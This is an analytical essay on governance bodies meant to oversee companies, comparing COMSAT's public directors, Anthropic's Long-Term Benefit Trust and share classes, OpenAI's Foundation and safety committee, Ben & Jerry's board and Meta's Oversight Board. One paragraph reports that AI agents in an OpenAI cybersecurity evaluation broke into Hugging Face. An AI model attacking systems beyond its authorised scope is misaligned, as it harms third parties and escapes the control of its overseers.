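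Presidents gave one seat on the Communications Satellite Corporation's board to George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of unions. Another went to Frederic Donner, a former chief executive of General Motors. After Meany died, President Carter nominated another AFL-CIO official, Thomas R. Donahue, to replace him, which suggests the White House saw the seat as labour's (Carter 1980, *Communications Satellite Corporation Nomination of Thomas R. Donahue*).

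Meany does not seem to have treated it that way. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Horace Moulton* (1985), Moulton, an AT&T lawyer who sat on the board from 1964 to 1973, called Meany his favourite director. He said Meany never interfered in labour questions and knew more than anyone about the politics of Congress. Meany did oppose paying directors an annual fee, and Moulton had heard that the others eventually approved one at a meeting Meany missed. If the story is true, one director with one vote in 15 had delayed a decision just by being present, though the decision did not matter to the public.

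Moulton remembered no real controversy on the board. Jerome Breslow, the company's secretary, gave a similar account in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984). Staff dealt with objections before meetings, and if a director still had doubts, the board would put off the vote. Breslow remembered very few recorded dissents. One came from John Johnson, an executive who ran a COMSAT subsidiary, over bringing in IBM as a business partner.

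These are friendly recollections from people who belonged to the company or its largest shareholder. A quiet board could also mean that managers dropped proposals they expected Meany to fight. But the presidential directors must have had opportunities to get involved, because COMSAT's board was unusually hands-on and, until the late 1970s, had to approve any spending above $100,000.

The arrangement had early critics. Herman Schwartz examined it in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965 and looked back to the Union Pacific Railroad, where Congress had created public directorships in the nineteenth century. According to DeMott's *Reweaving the Corporate Veil* (1977), those directors complained that the rest of the board treated them "as spies and antagonists". A public director can avoid this by being as agreeable as Meany, but then it is less clear what the public gains from having one.

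### Stone's proposal and the replies

In the 1970s the law professor Christopher Stone tried to design a better kind of public director. In his book *Where the Law Ends* (1975), he argued that fines and lawsuits often fail to deter large companies because the cost is spread thinly, it is hard to tell which individual is to blame, and employees have good reasons to keep embarrassing facts from the board. He therefore wanted to change how companies work internally.

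Under the plan DeMott describes, public directors would make up 10% of the board at large companies. A new federal commission would nominate them or, failing that, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A majority of the other directors would have to accept each nominee. The board could then remove a public director only by a unanimous vote, or by a two-thirds vote if it could show good cause. Shareholders would not vote on these directors.

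Stone wanted public directors to remind the board of its legal and ethical obligations, check that bad news could travel up through the company, and give employees someone to take concerns to. He did not expect them to win board votes. He blamed the poor record of the Union Pacific's public directors on vague duties and weak appointees.

DeMott was unconvinced. She wrote that public directors had also failed at COMSAT and at General Aniline and Film, a chemical company whose government-appointed boards one author called "the epitome of ineffectiveness". She thought it "irresistible" to conclude that the institution itself was at fault, however the government appointed the directors. She also expected executives to respond with hostility and evasion, and saw no good reason to take votes away from shareholders.

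Three failures are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, particularly when Stone was proposing to fix a specific fault. But General Aniline and Film counts against the idea that public directors only need more seats, because the government had appointed whole boards there. Stone's plan also has a weakness if the existing directors must approve each nominee, because they can turn down the ones most likely to cause trouble.

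The consumer advocate Ralph Nader proposed instead that each director look after one concern, such as employees, consumers or the environment, and that the board have its own staff. DeMott thought this would set the board against management and the directors against each other. In 1978 Harold Williams, the SEC's chairman, said he strongly opposed "special interest" directorships, an objection that fits Nader's plan better than Stone's. Congress adopted neither plan, but public representation on boards still has supporters, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has suggested it for AI companies.

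### Why seats are not power

A group with a fifth of the seats may have more or less than a fifth of the power. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often that voter could change the result.

Treat directors who always vote together as a single player. A coalition is any set of players who vote yes, and it wins if it has enough votes to pass a motion. A player is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that player. Let $\eta_i$ be the number of coalitions to which player $i$ is critical. The player's Banzhaf index is

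$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j},$$

which is that player's share of all the cases in which somebody is critical.

Take a board of 15 that needs eight votes to pass a motion. Three public directors vote together, and the other 12 split into two blocs of six. There are four winning coalitions:

- The two blocs of six have 12 votes, and both are critical.
- The first bloc and the public directors have nine votes, and both are critical.
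- The second bloc and the public directors also have nine votes, and again both are critical.
- All three together have 15 votes, and nobody is critical, because any two of them would still win.

Suppose a board has two blocs of six directors and three public directors who vote together. Any two of these groups can outvote the third. Each group is critical to two winning coalitions, so each has a voting power index of one third, and the three public directors have as much voting power as either bloc of six. But if the other 12 directors vote as a single bloc, they always win, and the public directors have no voting power.

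| How the other 12 directors vote | Public directors' share of the power |
| --- | --- |
| Each independently | 24% |
| In blocs of six and six | 33% |
| In blocs of seven and five | 33% |
| In blocs of eight and four | 0% |
| All together | 0% |

If one director moves from the smaller bloc to the larger one, changing the split from seven-and-five to eight-and-four, the public directors lose all their power to decide votes, although they keep their three seats.

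COMSAT's board had six directors elected by the carriers, six elected by the other shareholders and three appointed by the President. Any two of these groups voting together had a majority, so on paper the President's appointees held a third of the power whenever the carriers disagreed with the other shareholders. But Joseph Charyk, COMSAT's president, told the COMSAT History Project that the carriers' directors stayed out of discussions on how the company should enter the domestic satellite market, where their own employers had a stake. If they also stayed out of the vote, the six directors elected by the other shareholders could outvote the three public directors. A sensible rule about conflicts of interest would then have removed the public directors' voting power on one of the company's biggest decisions.

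The same reasoning applies to a German board with ten shareholder directors and ten worker directors. When everyone votes, the casting vote has the same effect as giving the chair two votes out of 21, with 11 needed to win. If the shareholder directors, including the chair, vote together, they have 11 votes and always win, so the workers have a power index of zero despite holding half the seats.

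But if one ordinary shareholder director starts voting independently, the rest of the shareholders' side has ten votes, the workers have ten and the independent director has one. Any two of these three can form a majority, so each has an index of one third. On a board of nine with three worker directors, by contrast, the workers need two of the six shareholder directors to join them. Near-parity gives workers more power than their index of zero suggests, because even a small disagreement among the shareholder directors can let the workers win a vote.

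The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is never true of a real board, and it depends entirely on guessing the blocs correctly. It is most useful as a check on a proposal. Anyone offering the public three seats out of 15 should be able to say which of the other 12 directors are likely to disagree with each other, and about what. A body that elects most of the board, as Anthropic's trust generally does, need not rely on such disagreements.

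### What a minority director can do

Most votes on German supervisory boards seem to be unanimous, so counting votes misses much of what worker directors do, some of which involves exchanging information. Worker directors who also sit on works councils told researchers that being on the board gave them an advantage because they learned things they would not otherwise have known. Companies can benefit too. In a 1980s survey, German companies generally accepted worker directors, partly because these directors knew things about the business that the other directors did not.

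A minority director can also affect the agenda by requesting a report or asking the board to wait. At COMSAT, where the board preferred postponing a vote to overriding a dissenter, one persistent director could in principle have caused a useful delay. This depends on the board's customs, though, and a chair in a hurry can call the vote anyway.

A worker or public director's last resort is to vote no and have the dissent recorded in the minutes. On a board that almost never splits, a recorded dissent is a clear sign that something is wrong, and it may make the other directors consider how a court would view the decision. It loses this effect if the same director dissents every month.

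These methods probably work best on matters the majority cares little about. Jäger and colleagues make this point about wages, which owners care about a great deal. By the same logic, a public director at an AI developer might well get the company to report incidents more thoroughly, but would find it much harder to stop the release of a profitable model.

The law also limits how far these directors can act as anyone's representative. German worker directors owe their duty to the company, even though only its employees elected them. American directors face a similar problem when one investor or union puts them on a board. The law firm Honigman describes a Michigan case in which the United Auto Workers union invested in a broadcasting company and chose two of its directors, whom a plaintiff accused of breaching their duty to the company and its shareholders. Honigman advises such directors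 to be very open about whom they represent and, where the conflict is acute, to let directors with no stake in the matter make an informed decision. It thinks courts leave them considerable room to argue for the shareholder who chose them, unless they engage in real self-dealing.

A public director would have more freedom to act for the public at a public benefit corporation, because its board has a balancing duty. Confidentiality would be a harder constraint, since directors generally have to keep the company's secrets, even from the people they are supposed to represent. If a public director learned that executives had dismissed a safety warning, she could question them, ask for a delay and vote against the release. She could not tell the public why unless the company's rules or a whistleblower law allowed it.

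## Trusts and foundations that elect the board: Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike a single public director on a board of seven, a body that elects four of the directors should not need allies to win a vote. Two of the largest AI developers have such a body. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a non-profit foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI's commercial company. How much power this gives the body depends on who can overrule it, as OpenAI's employees effectively did in 2023.

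### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic (2026) completed its stock market listing on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all. The buyers got a claim on future profits and very little say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the company divides money from votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds the employees' stock:

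| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
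| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. The founders' single Class F share always carries a majority of that vote, however much new stock the company issues. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80% of that stake, but they would keep their voting majority.

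If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so an investor would need several years to replace the directors.

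The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the new Class F share before the listing. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the share gave the founders more power without removing the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. Outside investors lost the most. Amazon and Google own roughly 14% and 13% of the company and have no general vote.

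### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. In October 2026 Lichtenberg counted four trustees and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

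Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Three people can therefore decide who joins a body that elects most of the board of a company worth well over $1 trillion.

Anthropic keeps some influence over the choice of trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explains that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Under the current rules, they also notify the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally calls for independent directors on such committees but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, which is why an executive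 can serve on the committee.

Anthropic's trustees have changed quickly. The company's board picked the original five after a year-long search, and only Shah is left. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg counted in October.

The trustees' expertise has also shifted. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. None of the four current trustees comes from that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right, although two trustees have national security backgrounds and are well placed to think about cyberattacks and weapons.

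The trustees' powers are narrow. They can elect and remove directors, give advice, and approve the few Risk Reports that need their approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy in its listing documents.

The trustees have a good claim to information. Under their 2023 agreement with the company, they can ask for whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or when answering would plainly take more effort than it was worth. The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter before the listing: transferring a sufficiently capable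 model and transferring a majority of the shares.

### Four seats against three

Anthropic's board has seven seats, so a motion needs four votes when everyone is present. The trust elects four of the directors, which is enough to pass a motion if they vote together.

The board has rarely had all four of the trust's directors. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of an older charter, the trust was due to gain the right to elect three of the board's then five directors in November 2024. The trust did not have four of seven directors until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October.

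That left three directors whom the trust had chosen: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

| Situation | Trust's directors | Other directors | Result if each side votes together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
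| One trust seat vacant, chief executive breaks ties | 3 | 3 | The chief executive's side wins |
| One trust seat vacant, nobody breaks ties | 3 | 3 | The motion fails |

The second row describes the board before the listing. The chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. One vacant seat was therefore enough to shift control of the board from the trust's directors to his side. It is unclear whether the new charter that came with the listing kept the tie-breaking rule.

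Without the rule, a tied motion fails, which would usually help management. If executives have approved a release and three directors want to stop it, a tie lets the release go ahead.

The same thing happens if one of the trust's four directors is ill or has to sit out a vote because of a conflict of interest. Zinner reports that the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of the four seats, so whoever gives that approval could in principle hold up the appointment that would take the trust from three votes to four.

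All this assumes that directors vote in blocs, which they may never do. The directors elected by the trust do not take instructions from it, and Hastings or Liddell might well agree with the Amodeis on most things. The trustees can remove a director whose votes they dislike, but the model may already be on sale by then.

### Who can overrule the trustees

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

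1. The trustees and the stockholders agree on the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree on it. This route was open only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders imposes it without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers called the third route a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as people learned how the trust worked and the technology became more dangerous. Before the listing, it was reportedly 85%. At that level, anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked this route.

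The listing seems to have changed who holds this power. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from their Class E stock, which carries no economic rights and no vote on ordinary matters. Presumably the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, since the employees' votes would then be unnecessary.

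This is quite different from requiring 85% of stockholders to agree, because a threshold that high needs almost everyone, including outside investors with their own reasons to object. The founders and the employees are much closer to each other. Employees know more than investors about what happens inside the company, and many joined because of its mission, so they may protect the trust better than a pension fund would. But they also work for the founders, and many hold stock that would lose value if the trust's directors held back a profitable model. How much protection employees offer depends on details such as how many must agree and whether they vote in secret.

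Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who does not support its mission. KSL's account, by two Reuters reporters, explains that the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit. Those rules do little to compel an unwilling director, so they would be a weak substitute for the trust.

### The case for the trust and the complaints about it

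Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company for better terms, but the general public cannot, even though it would suffer much of the harm if a model helped someone start a war or a pandemic. Company law makes directors answer to stockholders alone, so Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder" whose job is to consider everyone else's interests.

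Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, such as by ensuring that the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of racing to be first. It did not intend them to run the business, because it thought that profit and public benefit would favor the same choice in most decisions.

The override also has a sensible justification. Nobody had tried quite this arrangement before, and first attempts usually contain mistakes. If nobody could remove the trustees, the company could be stuck with incompetent or extreme ones for good. Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment", and Anthropic said it was not yet ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

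*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the important details and stockholders could overrule it. In October 2026, loops similarly complained that the trust agreement was still private, as was a voting agreement between the trust and other parties, which might limit whom the trust could appoint. The charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the trust, so loops inferred that the mechanism had to be in the private agreement.

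The secrecy is hard to defend, because the rules for dismissing a trustee don't contain prices or plans that competitors could use, as commercial contracts do. If the trust is supposed to give people more confidence in Anthropic, they should be able to read what the trust can do.

The slow appointments are easier to excuse, at least in part, because the trust looks for accomplished people with no conflicts of interest, and almost everyone who understands the AI business has some connection to it. loops assumes that Kreps, who runs a technology company, left because of such a conflict. But five months is a long time to leave a seat empty when the trust can lose its majority through a single vacancy.

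Morley and colleagues compare the way Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors to the way many non-profit hospitals fill their boards. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, though, a hospital board serves a town where people notice if the hospital gets worse and patients can complain.

### Signs of influence

The trust's clearest effect is on who sits on the board. Without it, founders and investors would have filled the seats held by Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. According to KSL, Liddell and Narasimhan are also the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust elected the directors who look most closely at dangerous models. The founders might have chosen similar people, though, since a streaming executive, a former White House official and a drug company chief would be normal choices for the board of any large American company.

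The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. This is the best-known decision they are said to have advised on, and it was expensive because Anthropic could have sold the model widely. But Anthropic might have limited the release anyway, since it had strong reasons of its own to be careful, including the damage to its reputation if criminals had used the model.

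There is no known case of the trust removing a director, or of its directors outvoting the founders. As at COMSAT, the lack of open conflict is hard to interpret, and it might only mean that nobody has tested the arrangement yet.

### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's board did face such a test. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that the non-profit's board controlled. The board was formally exceptionally independent, because investors could not vote the directors out and the directors' legal duty was to the mission.

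On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. The board had the right to refuse to reinstate Altman, but it would then have controlled a company with hardly any employees, while Microsoft employed the same people to build the same models with no non-profit in charge. Altman was back within four days.

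The board made this worse by giving almost no explanation. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a few directors who would not tell them what he had done. An oversight body that expects to make an unpopular decision needs to be able to explain it, which is difficult when the reasons are confidential.

People still disagree about whether safety had much to do with Altman's dismissal. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. As Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. WilmerHale also said the dismissal did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So the episode is better evidence of the board's power than of how a safety dispute would go. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them a dangerous test result.

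If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees have a formal way to overrule the trust, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get a similar result. Anthropic's process would be more orderly and at least require a vote, but it would also make the trust weakest against the same kinds of people who defeated OpenAI's board.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

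In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business and that the non-profit no longer control it. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware with any such plan, because they enforce the obligations of charities in their states and can sue them. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

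This is better evidence of influence than anything in Anthropic's case, because OpenAI's original plan is on record. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk also opposed the plan, so the attorneys general do not deserve all the credit, although they were best placed to stop it.

The restructuring went through in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company at the time, and it can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out conditions in a *Statement of No Objection*, and California's, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement with the company. The conditions that matter most for oversight are these:

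- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave stockholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the Foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the safety information that its directors see.
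- The company must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stricter than the usual balancing duty at a public benefit corporation. A director who approved a dangerous model because it would make money would be breaking the rule, not just weighing interests poorly. The condition still leaves room for argument, since a director can say that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

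The second condition lets the committee stop a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees generally have to work through directors.

The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation was also a director of the company except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. To dismiss the company's board for neglecting safety, most of the Foundation's directors would have had to dismiss themselves. The other members of the safety committee had the same conflict, because they also helped to run the company whose releases they could halt. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have at least two directors from outside the company's board within a year, but this reduces the overlap only a little.

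It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its veto. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had added safeguards, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its discussions are confidential. A quiet delay might work better than a public one, since executives do not have to defend themselves. But the confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the committee often sends models back or approves everything.

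The committee had an obvious occasion to act in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The power to stop releases was of little use because the harm happened in testing, but the committee could have demanded better isolation for test systems or held back later models until OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI does not appear to have announced either measure.

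### Ben & Jerry's after a quarter of a century

AI developers' trusts and foundations are too young to show what happens to a protected mission over decades, but Ben & Jerry's offers a longer record. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect its social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever took charge of finances and operations. Most of the board's members could choose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

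The conflict that people had feared came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The independent board had made the decision to serve its mission, but the cost fell on the shareholders of the parent company, Unilever. According to Fortune, several American states responded to the announcement by withdrawing almost $1 billion of pension fund investments from Unilever.

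Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks this shows why nobody should copy the arrangement. He told Fortune that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much damage they did to Unilever, and that they "couldn't easily be removed". He had assumed that nobody would repeat such an "ill-considered arrangement", until OpenAI gave non-profit directors control of a business in which other people had invested billions.

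Anthropic stresses that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, usually a virtue in an oversight body. Fried argues that this is a fault, because people who lose nothing when they are wrong are likely to be careless with other people's money.

He has a point about removal, since any group can go wrong and somebody should be able to replace its members. But the damage to Unilever should be weighed against the harm such a body can prevent. Letting shareholders have the final say makes some sense for an ice cream company, because selling in the wrong place does limited harm to strangers, but an AI developer that releases the wrong model could hurt millions of people who own none of its stock. A body could help prevent that only if it sometimes made decisions that lost shareholders money.

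Later events at Ben & Jerry's also suggest that its board had less power than Fried implies. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local manufacturer, which kept selling in the occupied territories. The independent board sued Unilever, and they settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became independent in December 2025. That month, new rules at Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit on board service, made chair Anuradha Mittal and two other members ineligible to stay on the board.

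The board could embarrass its owner, Unilever, and cost it money, but it could not enforce its decision. Unilever controlled the factories, the contracts and the payroll, and it could sell the part of the business in dispute. The board's main remedy was to go to court, which took months and ended in a private settlement. Term limits are reasonable as a general rule, but they also removed the board's most troublesome member.

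Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation are better protected than the Ben & Jerry's board in one respect, because the trust chooses most of the directors who control Anthropic and the Foundation chooses all of those who control OpenAI. But both could face the slower kind of pressure that the Ben & Jerry's board did. An owner or a group of executives can weaken an oversight body without abolishing it, by rewriting the rules on who may serve or by moving important work outside its authority.

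### Whom these bodies act for

The members of Anthropic's trust, including Bernanke, and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation are not representative, because the public did not choose them and cannot vote them out.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries. That purpose includes the interests of people whom the company affects. In an ordinary trust, a beneficiary who thinks the trustees are neglecting her interests can take them to court. Anthropic's trust has no such beneficiaries, so the people whom the company affects cannot sue on that basis. Morley and colleagues explain that the right to enforce the trust belongs instead to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

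If Anthropic's employees can help the founders overrule the trust, they hold it to account in a limited way. They are the only large group below the founders with a formal say over it. But they were not hired to represent anyone else, and although they can vote to weaken the trust, they cannot choose any of its trustees.

OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce its purpose on the public's behalf. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, but this accountability is weak and indirect. A Californian who dislikes how the Foundation oversees OpenAI can vote for a different attorney general, who might have more urgent cases. A user in Nigeria or Indonesia cannot vote in either state. Still, the 2025 restructuring showed that elected officials with a legal claim on a developer can make it change its plans. No public official has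 the same explicit role for Anthropic's trust.

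## Binding review of company decisions: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a particular post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has promised to comply. The Board has no say in who runs Meta, whereas Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation get most of their power from choosing directors. Meta quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company should not make so many important decisions about speech "on our own". The Board has been issuing rulings since early 2021, and these form a fairly long record of what binding review can do at a technology company.

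### From an appeal to a ruling

Meta had left a video on Facebook that used AI to fake a British local politician's views on immigration. In September 2026 the Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that the deepfake contained hate speech against refugees and should come down. MediaPost's *Oversight Board* (2026) covers this ruling and another that criticised Meta's protection against deepfakes.

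The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) allow users to appeal to the Board when Meta removes their post or leaves up someone else's post that they reported. Users must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and then have 15 days to go to the Board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.

A committee of Board members chooses cases by majority vote, normally within 90 days. It looks for cases that could guide many later decisions, so a user can be right and still get no hearing. In 2022 the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals and decided 12 cases, or about one for every 108,000 appeals. It has since decided cases faster, partly by issuing short "summary" decisions when Meta admits its mistake after the committee picks a case. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the Board has issued more than 200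 rulings in roughly five years.

Each standard case goes to a panel of five members, drawn at random from those available, with at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board keeps their names secret for their safety. The panel reads a statement from the user and an explanation from Meta, and can ask outside experts for research. Others can also submit comments. The American Civil Liberties Union, a United Nations special rapporteur and London's Metropolitan Police have done so, according to *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024).

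All five panellists must vote, and a majority decides if they cannot agree. The other members then see the draft ruling, and a majority of the whole Board can send the case to a new panel. Once the Board publishes its ruling, Meta has seven days to carry it out. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical capacity.

If every stage takes as long as the rules normally allow, about 200 days pass between Meta's final answer to the user and its compliance with the ruling. By then, nearly everyone who was going to see the post has seen it. The Board can decide urgent cases within 30 days, but only if Meta requests or agrees to it.

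### Rulings, recommendations and advisory opinions

The Board produces three kinds of decision, and only one of them binds Meta:

| Output | How it starts | What Meta has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling on a post or account | A user appeals or Meta refers the case | Carry it out within seven days, unless that could break the law |
| Recommendation | The Board attaches it to a ruling or an advisory opinion | Answer in public within 60 days |
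| Policy advisory opinion | Meta asks for guidance on a general policy | Answer in public within 60 days |

The Board has only recently begun to rule on whole accounts. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's first review of how Meta disables accounts. The review left the Board with "due process concerns", according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

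The Board's recommendations can have a wider effect than its rulings because they can change a rule that applies to billions of posts. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, and it reportedly carries out about three quarters. But Meta can refuse any recommendation as long as it replies, so the Board can only advise on general policies. A board with the same powers at an AI developer could therefore only advise on behaviour rules and safety policies.

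Users cannot appeal many of Meta's decisions, including those about private messages, anything on WhatsApp, or posts in Facebook's marketplace, and those Meta made to meet a legal obligation. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) lets members interpret Meta's content rules, ask for information, and order the company to allow or remove a post or to change a label on it, such as a warning screen. They have no powers beyond those in the charter, which does not mention how Meta ranks posts or designs its products.

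Douek points out that no law forces Meta to obey the Board's rulings, which are binding only for as long as Meta agrees that they are. In the trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2026) publishes, Meta promises only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts. Meta seems to have kept this promise in practice. A breach would be easy to spot, because anyone can check whether a post is back online.

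### The trust, the company and the people who choose

Meta did not want to employ the people who judge it, so it put two legal entities between itself and them. It funded a Delaware trust, which owns a limited liability company that pays the members and employs their staff. The charter sets out the Board's powers and the bylaws cover its procedures. If the documents conflict, the trust agreement prevails.

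Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board, so Meta cannot take away the Board's powers alone, nor can the Board extend them alone. Meta has more freedom with the bylaws. To rewrite the part on who may appeal and how, it needs only to consult the Board and get the trustees' consent.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other members jointly with them. Today a committee of members looks for candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Meta's current and former employees and their spouses cannot join. Members serve three-year terms, for nine years at most. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never because of a decision about content, and Meta stresses that it cannot fire anyone on the Board.

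This looks a lot like the way Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors. The one large difference is that Meta appoints the trustees who confirm the Board's members and approve its budget. Meta can also tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first 12 months of a renewed one. The second window seems to have been six months until an amendment in December 2025. Renewed terms last three years, so Meta has this power for half of a renewed term.

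The rules forbid trustees from interfering in cases, and there is no public sign that they have. But a company that wanted a more compliant Board could still influence it indirectly, by appointing trustees who reject candidates likely to challenge the company and who limit the Board's budget.

### Who the members are

The charter allows 11 to 40 members, and the board had 20 in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Members must cover seven regions, including "United States and Canada" and "Asia Pacific and Oceania", but the bylaws don't set a number of members for each. Five of the first 20 members were American. Two of the four original co-chairs were American law professors, and the others were a Colombian lawyer and a former prime minister of Denmark.

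One of the Oversight Board's founding members thinks its mix of members is still wrong. In *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published by Just Security, this member, who is a lawyer, asks for "fewer lawyers" and more people from outside North America and Europe. The member also wants the Board to add content creators, young people, ordinary users, and the workers who label data for AI systems.

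Lawyers are well suited to a body that interprets rules and writes reasoned decisions. But many of the Board's cases depend on slang, humour or local politics, which a teenager or a comedian might understand immediately, while a panel of professors has to commission research. The regional seat helps, although the other four panellists can outvote the member who knows the region.

Users did not authorise the Board's members and cannot vote them out. If the members represent users at all, they do so by resembling them, and 20 distinguished experts don't resemble Facebook's users very closely.

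### Money as a test of independence

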